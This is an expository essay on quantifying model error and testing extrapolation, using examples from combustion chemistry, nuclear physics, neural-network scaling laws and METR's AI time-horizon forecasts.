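The damper needed only one variable coefficient. *Representing model inadequacy* (Morrison, Oliver and Moser, 2016) applies the same approach to hydrogen combustion, where the faulty component is a whole list of chemical reactions. A detailed model of the process has 21 reactions among eight substances. Engineers often use shorter lists because simulating an engine requires solving the chemistry at every point in space and time. The shorter list in the paper has five reactions among seven substances.

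The short list performs badly. For a mixture starting at 1,300 kelvin, its final temperature is about 600 kelvin too low, while the simulated measurement noise has a standard deviation of only about 32 kelvin. Morrison and colleagues added a random correction, which they call a stochastic operator, to the equations for how the concentrations and temperature change. It has three parts:

- A random matrix moves atoms between substances, at rates proportional to the amount of each substance present. It also moves them in and out of two pools, one for hydrogen and one for oxygen, which represent atoms in substances that the short list leaves out.
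- Three additional reactions let atoms from both pools combine into water and two other compounds. The matrix cannot do this, because the rate has to depend on both pools at once.
- An energy term gives the pools a heat content, so that the temperature responds correctly when atoms enter or leave them.

The operator is random but always obeys the conservation laws. If E is a table listing the fractions of each substance's atoms that are hydrogen and oxygen, then the random matrix S must satisfy ES = 0. For example, if the matrix removes some water, the atoms must reappear in other substances, with two hydrogen atoms for each oxygen atom. The entries that transfer atoms from one substance to another cannot be negative, which prevents the matrix from removing a substance that has already run out.

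These rules set 42 of the matrix's 81 entries to zero and leave 33 free numbers. The additional reactions contribute three more unknowns and the energy term six, for a total of 42 unknowns. Each has its own distribution, whose centre and spread have to be estimated from the data. As with the damper, the aim is to find how much variation is needed across all the conditions, so predictions use fresh draws from these distributions.

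Morrison and colleagues calibrated the operator on 360 noisy observations generated by the detailed model from nine starting mixtures. Initial temperatures ranged from 1,200 to 1,400 kelvin, and the amount of fuel ranged from 0.9 to 1.1 times what the oxygen could burn completely. Fourteen observations had a γ of 0.01 or less, whereas a model with the right uncertainty would average between three and four. One was below 0.00003, the stricter threshold that accounts for testing 360 observations at once. The misses occurred disproportionately at the first and last observation times, and they suspect that the operator needs to depend on temperature.

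They then tried a mixture starting at 1,150 kelvin with 1.15 times the matching amount of fuel, both outside the calibrated range. The short list alone failed again, but with the operator every observation had a γ above 0.01. This success is more substantial than the damper's because the corrected component was badly wrong and strongly affected the prediction.

However, the new mixture was only slightly outside the calibration data. The calibration mixtures were 100 kelvin and 0.1 fuel units apart, and the new one was half that distance beyond the calibrated range in both temperature and fuel. The burning mixture also heats up quickly, so it soon reaches temperatures that the calibration covered. Morrison and colleagues predicted the same kinds of quantities that they had fitted, so the experiment did not test whether an embedded error term can predict an unobserved quantity. They had begun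 work on a hydrogen flame, which would be a better test, and on burning methane. Preliminary results suggested that an operator that mostly ignores temperature is too limited for such problems.

### Letting a parameter vary

Building such an operator requires access to the simulator's equations. Sargsyan and colleagues use a simpler form of embedding that works even if the analyst can only choose the simulator's parameters and read its output. They replace a fixed parameter θ with θ + δ, where δ is a random quantity whose spread the analyst estimates from the data. The simulator converts this spread into uncertainty about any output it can compute. The variance of a prediction then has two parts:

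total variance = average variance due to δ + variance due to uncertainty about θ and the spread of δ

Uncertainty about the parameters shrinks as data accumulate, but the model-error part levels off at a value that reflects how wrong the simulator is. Sargsyan and colleagues showed this by fitting a quadratic curve to noisy data from a more complicated one. As the number of observations rose from 10 to 10,000, parameter uncertainty kept falling while the model-error part settled at a roughly constant level. In an ordinary fit, the total uncertainty would have kept shrinking around the wrong curve, as it did for the engineer's stiffening spring.

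They also applied the method to the ignition time of n-dodecane, a fuel component. Their simulator has only two reactions, and they let two of its parameters vary. They first calibrated it on 42 laboratory measurements, whose noise the experimenters had estimated at about 10%. A fit without model error counted the simulator's errors as measurement noise and so overestimated the noise. When the parameters could vary, the estimate was closer to 10%.

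Next, they calibrated the same simulator on the output of a model with 2,289 reactions, run at 1,331 combinations of pressure, temperature and fuel mixture. These data contain no noise, so every discrepancy is due to model error. After so many observations, the ordinary fit had almost no uncertainty left but was still visibly wrong. With the embedded error, the predicted uncertainty matched the size of the discrepancies on average.

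This agreement is partly built into the method. No parameter value reproduces noiseless data exactly at every point, which makes the exact likelihood unusable, so Sargsyan and colleagues used an approximation that compares each observation with the mean and variance of its prediction. This approximation favors a predicted spread similar in size to the model's errors. They evaluated the result on the same 1,331 points, so it is weak evidence of how the intervals would perform under new conditions.

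The choice of which parameter to vary also matters more for unobserved quantities than for the data. Letting either the spring's stiffness or the hook's position vary could account for a 2 mm error in the stretch, but only a variable stiffness would make the period uncertain. Sargsyan and colleagues suggest comparing embeddings by how probable each one makes the data. But embeddings that explain the data equally well can give different predictions of q, and the analyst would then need physical knowledge to choose between them.

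A random parameter with the same distribution everywhere also does not capture the pattern that a simulator's errors usually follow. *Model Error Embedding with Orthogonal Gaussian Processes* (Kuppa, Panesi and colleagues, 2026) represents the embedded error as a Gaussian process that can vary over space and time. This reintroduces the confusion between parameters and error, so Kuppa and colleagues adapt Plumlee's orthogonality condition to separate them. When the simulator is linear, they add the error directly, and the method reduces to the ordinary output-level one.

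Outside the data, Kuppa and colleagues' predictions return to the prior, as they would with an output-level Gaussian process. To make the calculation manageable, Kuppa and colleagues represent the process as a weighted sum of a limited number of fixed functions. But these functions can fade towards zero far from the data, making the intervals narrow where the analyst knows least, and the team warns against extrapolating too far with this approximation. Predictions with an embedded error therefore still require either inputs near the data or a physical argument like the one about the damper's temperature.

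### Phenomena that nobody has recognised

Every form of embedding requires the modeller to know where the error could arise. If a system contains an unrecognised phenomenon, the model has no component for it and therefore no error term. Oliver and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure may fail to detect such a phenomenon. The measured quantities may be insensitive to it even though the quantity of interest depends on it. Validation would then succeed. The predictive assessment would also reveal no problem, because an analyst can examine the model's sensitivity only to its own components. An error in the trusted theory could escape detection in the same way.

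Suppose a mass of 5 is heavy enough to bend its support and rub against a guide rail, which the lighter masses never touched. The readings at masses of 1 and 2 would not change, and neither would any γ or the fall in the spread of c. But friction would slow the mass of 5, so its predicted maximum velocity would be too high.

Experiments at the top of the validation pyramid are most likely to expose such a phenomenon because they use systems like the one of interest. When that system does not exist yet, the closest available test is to predict existing measurements of a similar system without using them in the fit.

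## What a successful prediction of held-out systems shows

Held-out systems are measured systems that the analyst leaves out of the fit. How much she can learn about an unbuilt system by predicting them successfully depends mainly on which ones she leaves out.

### Choosing what to hold out

Most analysts split their data at random. In five-fold cross-validation, for example, they shuffle the measurements into five groups and predict each group from the other four. Almost every held-out point has neighbours on both sides, so this tests interpolation. The fit to the simple machine with friction would pass easily at efforts between 0.1 and 4, but it overpredicts the work at an effort of 20 by 74%.

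A test of extrapolation has to leave out a whole edge of the data, such as the largest systems or everything measured after a certain date. The gap between the fitted data and the held-out data should also resemble the gap in the real prediction. Suppose the analyst has data up to an effort of 4 and wants a prediction at 8. She can test her method by fitting the data up to 2 and predicting the result at 4. With plentiful data and no inadequacy term, her slope is 0.605 and her prediction is 12% too high. When she fits all the data up to 4, her prediction at 8 is 22% too high. Both predictions double the effort, but friction takes a growing share of the work, so even this well-matched test understated the error in the real prediction.

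Repeating the test with several cut-offs can show whether the error grows. *Nuclear Mass Predictions Using a Neural Network* (2025) trained a correction to a nuclear theory on the masses known in 1983, then tested it on the masses added in successive periods up to 2020. The correction still improved predictions of masses measured more than 30 years later.

The held-out data must not influence any earlier decision. In the same work, the researchers chose some of the network's settings by how well it predicted eight sets of distant nuclei, so good results on those sets are not independent evidence. The test by date is independent only if the researchers used none of the later masses to choose the settings. The safest approach is to publish a prediction before anyone makes the measurement.

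### Coverage and scoring

About 90% of held-out outcomes should fall inside an analyst's 90% intervals, but a handful of cases is a weak test of this. The table gives the probability of a good-looking result for intervals labeled 90% whose true coverage may be lower, assuming the cases are independent.

| True coverage | 5 of 5 inside | At least 18 of 20 inside | At least 90 of 100 inside |
|---|---|---|---|
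| 90% | 59% | 68% | 58% |
| 80% | 33% | 21% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 17% | 4% | under 0.01% |
| 50% | 3% | 0.02% | under 0.01% |

Intervals that cover only 70% of outcomes have a one in six chance of containing all five outcomes in a test of five cases. If the analyst first considers every coverage from 0 to 100% equally likely, and the intervals then contain all five outcomes, Bayes' rule gives a 53% probability that the true coverage is below 90% and a 5% probability that it is below 61%.

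Real cases are rarely independent. Predictions for five networks of the same design, or for five neighbouring nuclei, tend to err in the same direction, so the five cases may provide little more information than one or two independent ones.

Coverage also takes no account of width. A forecaster could state an infinitely wide interval nine times out of ten and an absurdly narrow one the tenth time, and her 90% intervals would have the right coverage. A proper score prevents this, because a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating what she really believes. One example is the continuous ranked probability score:

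CRPS = ∫ (F(t) − 1[t ≥ y])² dt

Here F(t) is the stated probability that the outcome is at most t, y is the actual outcome, and 1[t ≥ y] equals 1 if t is at least y and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. The score has the same units as the outcome, and for a single-number forecast it equals the absolute error.

At an effort of 20, the machine delivers 6.5 units of work. The prediction from the output-level fit, 11.3 ± 1.1, scores 4.2, where lower scores are better. The wider prediction from experiments on the simulator, 13.0 ± 7.8, scores 3.9. Its centre is further from the truth, but it does slightly better because it allowed for a large error. Widening it to 13.0 ± 78 would worsen the score to 18.4, so a forecaster would not benefit from claiming to know almost nothing.

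### Nuclei that physicists measured later

Nuclear physics suits such tests because physicists keep measuring new nuclei, and theories cover nearly all of them. In *Bayesian approach to model-based extrapolation of nuclear observables*, Neufcourt, Cao and colleagues (2018) studied the energy needed to remove two neutrons from a nucleus. They took 12 published theories and fitted a Gaussian process to each theory's errors, as a function of the numbers of protons and neutrons. The Gaussian process is an inadequacy term fitted in sequence, without adjusting the theory's own parameters.

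Several earlier studies had tested such corrections on nuclei chosen at random from the known region. Neufcourt and colleagues instead trained theirs on 537 values from a 2003 compilation and predicted 55 values that first appeared in the 2016 edition. The table shows root-mean-square errors in millions of electronvolts (MeV) for five of the theories, calculated only from nuclei with at least 20 protons.

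| Theory | Without correction | With Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|
| SkM* | 1.01 | 0.49 |
| DD-PC1 | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| UNEDF0 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| FRDM-2012 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| HFB-24 | 0.37 | 0.40 |

The correction halved the error of the cruder theories but did not improve HFB-24, whose developers had already fitted it so closely to measured masses that the remaining errors look like noise. The correction also helped much less when the data included light nuclei. The error of SkM* then fell only from 1.25 to 0.96 MeV, and that of UNEDF0 from 0.78 to 0.73 MeV.

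Coverage was close to the stated levels, and for most theories the intervals were slightly too wide. The exception was again HFB-24, whose intervals were too narrow. Its developers had used a 2012 compilation that contained some of the test nuclei. Because the theory's errors on the training data were so small, the Gaussian process predicted small errors everywhere. With 55 cases, the observed coverage of a 68% interval has a standard error of about six percentage points, or more if misses are correlated between neighbouring nuclei. The test could therefore detect a serious fault in the intervals but not a slight one.

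Neufcourt and colleagues point out that these 55 nuclei were also fairly close to the training data. For tin, the correction fades to zero soon after the last measured isotope.

Astrophysicists need predictions for nuclei far beyond those measured, because stars make many heavy elements through nuclei that no laboratory has produced. Neufcourt, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Quantified limits of the nuclear landscape*, combined 11 corrected theories to estimate which nuclei can exist. On nuclei measured after 2003, the combination's errors in the energy needed to remove neutrons were 0.30 MeV for one neutron and 0.45 MeV for two. The heaviest nickel isotope with a measured mass in their data was nickel-73, and they predicted that the heaviest that holds together would be nickel-92, which has 19 more neutrons. They estimated that about 7,700 nuclei can exist, give or take 530, when experiments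 had found only around 3,000.

Nobody can calculate the coverage of those distant intervals yet. The individual theories gave totals between 6,600 and 8,600, so most of the uncertainty comes from disagreement between theories in a region where none of them has been tested. According to *Nuclear-physics-guided Gaussian Processes* (2026), the mean function, which is the part of the prediction that remains when the data are too far away to help, matters most in extrapolation. Building nuclear physics into that mean helped, but did not seem to be enough for confident predictions of the most exotic isotopes.

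### When coverage fails to carry over

Good coverage in a random split does not guarantee good coverage beyond the data. In *Directional correlations in nuclear charge-radius model residuals enable extrapolation with calibrated uncertainties*, Kar, Bagchi and colleagues (2026) showed this for the charge radius, which measures how far a nucleus's protons spread out. They corrected the predictions of two theories using each theory's errors on neighbouring nuclei. They trained on 885 nuclei from a 2013 compilation and held out 129 that appeared only in a later one, most of them beyond the measured range for their element. They fixed this test set before making any modelling choices.

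For the first theory, the typical error with the correction was 10.3 thousandths of a femtometre in cross-validation and 13.1 on the later nuclei. Without the correction, the errors were 21.8 and 17.6. The correction therefore halved the error in the random cross-validation test but cut it by only a quarter in the realistic test on later nuclei.

Kar and colleagues adjusted the widths of their 68% intervals until they covered 68% of cases in a random cross-validation test. On the later nuclei, the intervals covered 69.8% of cases for one theory and 63.6% for the other, with a standard error of 4.1 points. They also tried a version of the correction that treated an extra proton like an extra neutron. It was adjusted to the same 68%, so coverage in cross-validation did not distinguish the two versions. On the later nuclei, however, the second version covered 86% of cases, with intervals almost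 twice as wide. The theories' errors stay similar over several added neutrons but change abruptly with each added proton, and the second version treated those jumps as general unpredictability, which made its intervals too wide.

Good test results don't rule out a large error for a particular nucleus. Calcium-52 lies only two neutrons beyond the range measured by 2013, but its radius is unexpectedly large, and the corrected prediction missed it by 35.7 thousandths of a femtometre, nearly three times the typical error. The other theory's uncorrected prediction for calcium-52 was almost exactly right, and the correction made it worse. The method reproduced an equally abrupt change in strontium well because measured isotopes lie on both sides of it. The calcium-52 radius did fall inside the prediction's 95% interval, but that interval was no wider than usual because nothing in the data for nearby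 nuclei indicated that the radius would be unusual.

### Predicting the loss of large neural networks

Developers of neural networks face a similar problem, because the largest networks cost too much to train more than once. They train many small ones, fit a curve called a scaling law, and use it to predict the loss of a large one. The loss is an average penalty for giving low probability to the right answer, so lower is better. The most common curve is the Chinchilla law, named after a 2022 study of language models:

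L(N, D) = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of adjustable weights in the network and D is the amount of training data. The calibration parameters are A, B, α, β and E. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain however large the network and its data became. The law is a simulator without an inadequacy term, so it does not allow for the possibility that the curve has the wrong shape.

In *Predict before you train*, Uslu, Nachman and Ré (2026) tested such a law on networks that classify jets, the sprays of particles produced in collider experiments. They fitted it to 136 small training runs and only then trained five larger networks, using up to 113 times as much computing as the largest run in the fit.

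| Compute, relative to the largest fitted run | Measured loss | Predicted loss | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 0.7859 | 0.7807 | −0.66% |
| 10 times | 0.7706 | 0.7732 | +0.34% |
| 19 times | 0.7675 | 0.7678 | +0.04% |
| 37 times | 0.7634 | 0.7633 | −0.02% |
| 113 times | 0.7583 | 0.7567 | −0.22% |

The law's average error was 0.26%. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the measured losses differ by less than 4% from the first network to the last. Guessing the average of all five losses for each network would have given an error of only about 1%. The law did considerably better than that guess, which also requires knowing the measured losses.

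A more demanding test is to compare the predicted and actual improvements from extra computing. From the first held-out network to the last, the loss fell by 0.0276, while the law predicted a fall of 0.0240, 13% too small. From the second to the last, it predicted a fall about a third larger than the real one. Five networks are too few to establish a pattern, but a law whose irreducible loss is too low would eventually overestimate the improvement in this way. The fit put the irreducible loss at practically zero, and Uslu and colleagues found that anything up to about 0.2 would fit the data nearly as well.

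The predictions were single values without intervals, so their coverage can't be assessed. The test still has two strengths that are rare in this field. The predictions were made before the large networks existed, and the law stayed accurate even though those networks went through their training data about 2.8 times, while the small ones never finished a single pass.

### The shape of the curve

The choice of formula can matter more than the amount of data, and a random split may favour the wrong one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, argue that the Chinchilla law goes wrong because it adds separate terms for weights and data, as if more data helped a small network and a large one equally. Their alternative raises the sum of those two terms to a power k:

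L(N, D) = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

When k is 1, this is the Chinchilla law. They compared both with Farseer, a nine-parameter law, on a published set of 404 language-model runs and on a second set of their own runs. In the main test, they grouped the published runs by their ratio of data to weights, held out the eight runs that used the most compute in each of 14 groups, and fitted every law to the remaining runs. The table gives average percentage errors for these 112 held-out runs and for three other tests, which used separate fits.

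| Law | Random held-out runs, published set | 112 most expensive runs | Seven far larger runs, published set | Three far larger runs, own set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 0.77 | 2.34 | 2.46 | 5.17 |
| Farseer | 1.73 | 0.80 | 2.43 | 3.98 |
| Skaling | 0.41 | 0.60 | 2.31 | 0.70 |

In the random test, the Chinchilla law was clearly more accurate than Farseer, but on the 112 expensive runs its error was three times as large. Chinchilla also explained 99.5% of the variation in the randomly held-out losses, but that figure gave no warning of the larger error because the law's errors are concentrated at the corners of the grid, where a network is very large or very small for its data. Errors with such a systematic pattern are model inadequacy rather than noise.

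Skaling was the most accurate of these laws in every column. It was more than seven times as accurate as Chinchilla on three very large runs but barely ahead on seven others. Videau and colleagues, who tested the laws, also designed Skaling. A fairly simple alternative, which fits a separate curve to each ratio of data to weights, had an average error of 0.99% on the 112 runs and was slightly better than Skaling at the ratios closest to optimal. But it cannot predict what happens if a developer changes the ratio.

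### The loss that remains at the end

Skaling and Chinchilla both fit the published runs well, but the estimated irreducible loss is 0.03 with Skaling and 0.45 with Chinchilla. Videau and colleagues explain that none of the runs is large enough for the loss to level off, so the data cannot distinguish a slowly falling term from a constant. This is the same identifiability problem as before, but here it is between two parameters of the same curve.

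Changing the sample has a similar effect even if the formula stays the same. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to independent samples of small language models with 4 to 34 million weights. The fitted curves agreed near the data but diverged farther from it, and the estimates of irreducible loss varied widely.

Two invented curves show why this is hard to notice. Let x be the amount of training data relative to some reference point. The first curve, x^−0.06, falls towards zero, while the second, 0.2 + 0.8x^−0.075, never falls below 0.2. They have the same value and slope at x = 1.

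| Data, relative to the reference | No irreducible loss | Irreducible loss of 0.2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 0.871 | 0.873 | 0.2% |
| 100 times | 0.759 | 0.766 | 1% |
| 1,000 times | 0.661 | 0.677 | 2% |
| 1,000,000 times | 0.437 | 0.484 | 11% |

A held-out test at a hundred times the data with an error of 1% could not distinguish these curves, though they differ greatly at a million times the data. In *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, Zhao and Ren (2026) note that uncertainty about an exponent widens a forecast with the logarithm of the distance, but they calculate their bands assuming that the irreducible loss is known and that the power law continues to hold.

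The uncertainty can reverse a practical decision. Lourie and colleagues compared two places to put a network's normalisation layers, which keep its internal values in a steady range. One arrangement did better at every scale they trusted. The other was predicted to overtake it eventually if each arrangement had its own irreducible loss, but not if both shared the same value. They recommend comparing the curves near the data, where their laws had successfully predicted networks about ten times larger than those in the fit. Even there, they needed to try 256 training settings at each size to get an accurate law, and with 16 or fewer they could not find a usable one.

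### From loss to benchmark scores

People usually care about a network's loss because they want to know whether it will answer questions correctly or write working code. Developers usually predict this in two stages. They first predict a loss on the task itself, such as one based on the probability the network gives to the correct answers, and then convert that loss into accuracy. *Signal and Noise* (2025) tests this approach by using models with 190 million to 1 billion weights to predict the benchmark score of one with 13 billion.

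The second stage can turn a small error into a large one. Suppose that accuracy on a four-choice test follows an S-shaped curve, from 25% for guessing up to 100%:

accuracy = 0.25 + 0.75 / (1 + exp(20(L − 1)))

At a loss of 1.00, the model scores 62.5%, and at 0.98 it scores 69.9%. A 2% error in the predicted loss, which would be respectable for a scaling law, therefore causes an error of about seven points in the predicted accuracy. At a loss of 1.30, the same 0.02 change in loss changes the score by only 0.1 points. If all the small models have losses above 1.30, they all score about 25%, and with 1,000 questions the chance variation in each score is about 1.4 points. Their accuracies would then not show where the rise begins.

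How researchers measure the error also matters. *Signal and Noise* divides the difference between predicted and true scores by the true score. On a four-choice test, where guessing scores 25%, a forecast of 25% for a model that scores 30% has a relative error of only 17%, although it missed the entire improvement over guessing. The paper also considers the easier problem of using small models to predict which of several training datasets will produce the best larger model. A developer choosing a dataset needs to rank the datasets correctly but can tolerate errors in the predicted scores.

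Researchers disagree about how predictable accuracy is. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) calls it uncertain whether scaling laws can predict accuracy directly. Later the same year, *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) proposed a law that does so without using the intermediate loss, and claimed that the training budget predicts accuracy on several popular benchmarks. Both can be right because tasks differ. Lourie and colleagues cite earlier work in which as few as 39% of tasks scaled reliably, so successful predictions on a chosen group of benchmarks are weak evidence that predictions will succeed on a new one.

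They also cite evidence for a more dependable link between loss and ability. Models trained on the same data that reach equal loss have roughly equal abilities, even if their sizes and designs differ. Uslu and colleagues found a similar pattern for jets across 141 networks, where those with lower loss in the initial training tended to do better on two standard classification tasks. The trend was consistent, but they did not publish a numerical forecast to compare with the results.

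Another way to make the problem easier is to predict a difference. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) examines how reducing the training examples for one skill delays a model's learning of it. In the chess experiments, separate tests hold out larger reductions, other model sizes, a different training schedule and the two largest models, with no refitting. But each forecast starts from the measured progress of a model of the same size that received all the examples. Such a forecast can help someone decide what data to collect, but it requires an existing large model.

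### What a success licenses

A successful test on held-out systems supports further predictions only of the same quantity, for the same family of systems, at about the same distance from the data.

Kar and colleagues applied the distance limit to their own work, publishing predictions for 1,008 unmeasured nuclei that are all within six neutrons of the measured range for their element. The theories' errors stay correlated over roughly that distance. The limit would have excluded nickel-92, which is 19 neutrons beyond the measured range. Likewise, the jet result supports a forecast at about a hundred times the computing of the fitted runs, but gives much less support for one at ten thousand times, where an irreducible loss of 0.2 would matter more.

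Successfully predicting one quantity does not show that a model can predict another, even a closely related one. The largest jet network matched a specialised physics network on overall accuracy, at 94.3% against 94.4%. But the jet network was about 5% worse on a stricter measure of how well each network rejects ordinary jets while finding those from top quarks. A correct forecast of their accuracy would not have revealed this difference.

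It is harder to decide which systems belong to the same family. Videau and colleagues found that the best ratio of data to weights fell as compute increased in the published runs, whereas their law implied that it should rise in their own runs. Both sets contain language models, so an outsider might well have treated them as one family. According to Lourie and colleagues, changing the training data is enough to break the link between loss and ability.

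This rule still allows predictions for systems that differ from the old ones, because only differences that could change the predictive model's error matter. The analyst can sometimes test for those differences by leaving out a whole family of systems at a time. If a law fitted to four developers' models predicts the fifth developer's, whichever developer she leaves out, she has some reason to expect it to work for a sixth. But this test gives her only five cases, however many models each developer has trained.

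## An AI capability forecast written as a calibration problem

Many forecasts of AI use the time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. The length is the time that a skilled person needs for the task, so the scale has no maximum, unlike a test score. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) and found that the horizon of the leading systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Anyone who extends this trend to systems that do not exist yet is extrapolating from a simulator, and we can write the forecast in Kennedy and O'Hagan's form:

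log₂ h(t) = a + t/d + δ(t) + ε

Here h(t) is the measured horizon of a leading system released at time t. The simulator is the straight line a + t/d. Its calibration parameters are a, the line's height at the starting date, and d, the doubling time, so the slope 1/d is the number of doublings per year. The inadequacy δ(t) is how far real progress departs from the line. When δ is 1, horizons are twice as long as the line predicts, and when it is −1, they are half as long. The error ε arises mainly because METR can test each system on only a limited sample of tasks.

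The doubling time is a tuning parameter. It summarises the combined effect of investment, chips and research ideas, and no separate experiment could measure it. A doubling time of 196 days with a δ that rises by 0.93 every year gives the same curve as a doubling time of 131 days with no δ. The measurements cannot distinguish between these two descriptions, but their forecasts will differ if δ later stops rising.

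### From task results to a time horizon

METR's current suite, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A program scores each attempt as a success or a failure. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the calculation begins with how long each task takes a human. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. If it has no reliable times for a task, it uses an expert's estimate or the time recorded during quality checks.

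Each AI system then attempts every task about six times. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write as

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(T)

where p is the probability of success on a task that takes a person T minutes. The constant α is higher for more capable systems, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At 50% success the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. For example, a system with an α of 4 and a β of 0.5 has a 50% horizon of 256 minutes. Its 80% horizon, the length at which the curve passes through 80%, is only about 37 minutes.

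In the last step, METR fits a straight line to the logarithms of the leading systems' horizons against their release dates. The slope gives the doubling time. The earlier steps don't use release dates, so the method doesn't force the horizons to grow exponentially.

A system with a 50% horizon of two hours can have a success rate far from 50% on an individual two-hour task. METR examined the results of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

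### Errors that the measurements share

METR estimates the uncertainty from task sampling by repeatedly redrawing its tasks and runs at random and recalculating the horizon. In January 2026, METR (2026) put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with a 95% interval from 170 to 729. This interval corresponds to a standard deviation of about half a doubling.

Every system attempts the same tasks, so ε is not independent across systems, and these errors average out less along the trend than independent errors would. When METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, its estimate for a late-2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The doubling time for systems released since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. Some of the sampling error therefore tilts the whole line instead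 of scattering points around it, and an analyst who treats it as independent noise will be too confident about d.

Errors in the human times affect the slope less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for the small number of human attempts, the failed attempts and the tasks that no human completed. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would multiply or divide all the horizons by 2.3, but this would mainly change the intercept *a*. At a doubling time of 131 days, a factor of 2.3 shifts a predicted date by about five months. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had assigned stronger professionals to the harder tasks, which would affect the slope.

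The scale may also be uneven. Nguyen and Fithian refitted the results of 26 AI systems with a flexible curve relating human time to difficulty for AI. Difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, so raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 takes a much smaller gain in ability than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Their curve predicted held-out task results better than a straight line did. They see no reason why longer tasks should follow the roughly linear relationship found so far. If the curve flattens again at longer tasks, steady growth in ability would produce a sudden jump in the horizon, which would appear in the equation as a positive δ.

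METR's task suite has since changed again. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the latest results in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some capabilities were still growing exponentially. Systems did worse on work that needs judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff did not consider any of the designs useful. A trend fitted to automatically scored software tasks would need its own inadequacy term before anyone used it to predict performance on such work.

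### How much the fit window matters

METR's January release gives three doubling times, depending on how far back the fit goes. Extending each trend by two years from METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 shows how the choice of fit affects a forecast.

| Systems included | Doubling time | Doublings in two years | Horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.7 | 160 hours |
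| Since 2023 | 131 days | 5.6 | 570 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 8.2 | 3,500 hours |

At 40 hours a week, the forecasts for early 2028 range from four weeks of work to about a year and nine months. The starting point is also uncertain, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives it a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In March, after publishing these doubling times, METR corrected a mistake in its calculations.

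The stated uncertainty about the slope does not account for the disagreement between the forecasts. METR's 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days. With a starting value of exactly 12 hours, this interval gives 280 to 1,360 hours after two years, which excludes both other forecasts. The interval reflects uncertainty from the sample of tasks, but it is calculated as if one straight line described the whole period. O'Hagan's estimates for the hot object likewise depended on the range of times.

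The choice of window is therefore an assumption about δ. An analyst who fits only the systems released since 2024 assumes that the recent pace will last, while one who extends the line from 2019 treats the recent speed-up as temporary. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, plots another possibility, in which the doubling time lengthens from 3.5 months to seven months by the end of 2026.

### Four shapes that fit the same data

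A Bayesian reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong in early 2026, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, replaced METR's two separate fits with a single model. It uses item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who have answered questions of unequal difficulty. In its standard form, the probability that system i succeeds on task j is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−sⱼ(Aᵢ − Dⱼ)))

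where Aᵢ is the system's ability and Dⱼ the task's difficulty. The discrimination sⱼ is high if a task separates strong systems sharply from weak ones. The reanalysis makes the average difficulty rise with the logarithm of human time and lets each task deviate from that average at random.

These deviations were large. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard as an average task 4.7 times as long. At two standard deviations, the ratio is about 23. Human time therefore predicts the difficulty of an individual task only loosely, although it predicts difficulty better across the whole suite.

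Ability follows a smooth curve over time, plus a random deviation for each system. The reanalysis used four curves. A linear curve means exponential growth in the horizon, a quadratic allows that growth to accelerate, a power law can bend either way, and a saturating curve approaches a ceiling. The latest system in the data was GPT-5.2, from December 2025. The table gives the mean date at which the 50% horizon reaches each of two lengths, with 95% intervals. The longer length, 125 years, is a threshold for automated coding associated with the forecasting group AI Futures.

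| Curve for ability | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

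In the forecasts for 125 years, the linear and quadratic curves each give a mean date outside the other's interval. Yet all four curves fitted the existing results about equally well. Each had a Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, of 0.067. Their ELPD-LOO scores, which sum the logarithms of the probabilities a model gives to results left out of the fit, differed by at most about six points.

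A gap of six points in log probability would correspond to odds of about 400 to 1 if the task results were independent, but they are far from independent. Nguyen and Fithian found that repeated runs of one system on one task all had the same outcome 83% of the time, when independent runs would have agreed about 60% of the time.

The test is also poorly suited to choosing between trajectories. ELPD-LOO usually leaves out one result at a time, so the fit still includes the same system's results on all the other tasks. Those results largely determine the system's estimated ability, whichever trajectory the analyst assumes, so the test measures interpolation. To compare the trajectories as forecasts, the analyst would have to leave out all the systems released after a certain date.

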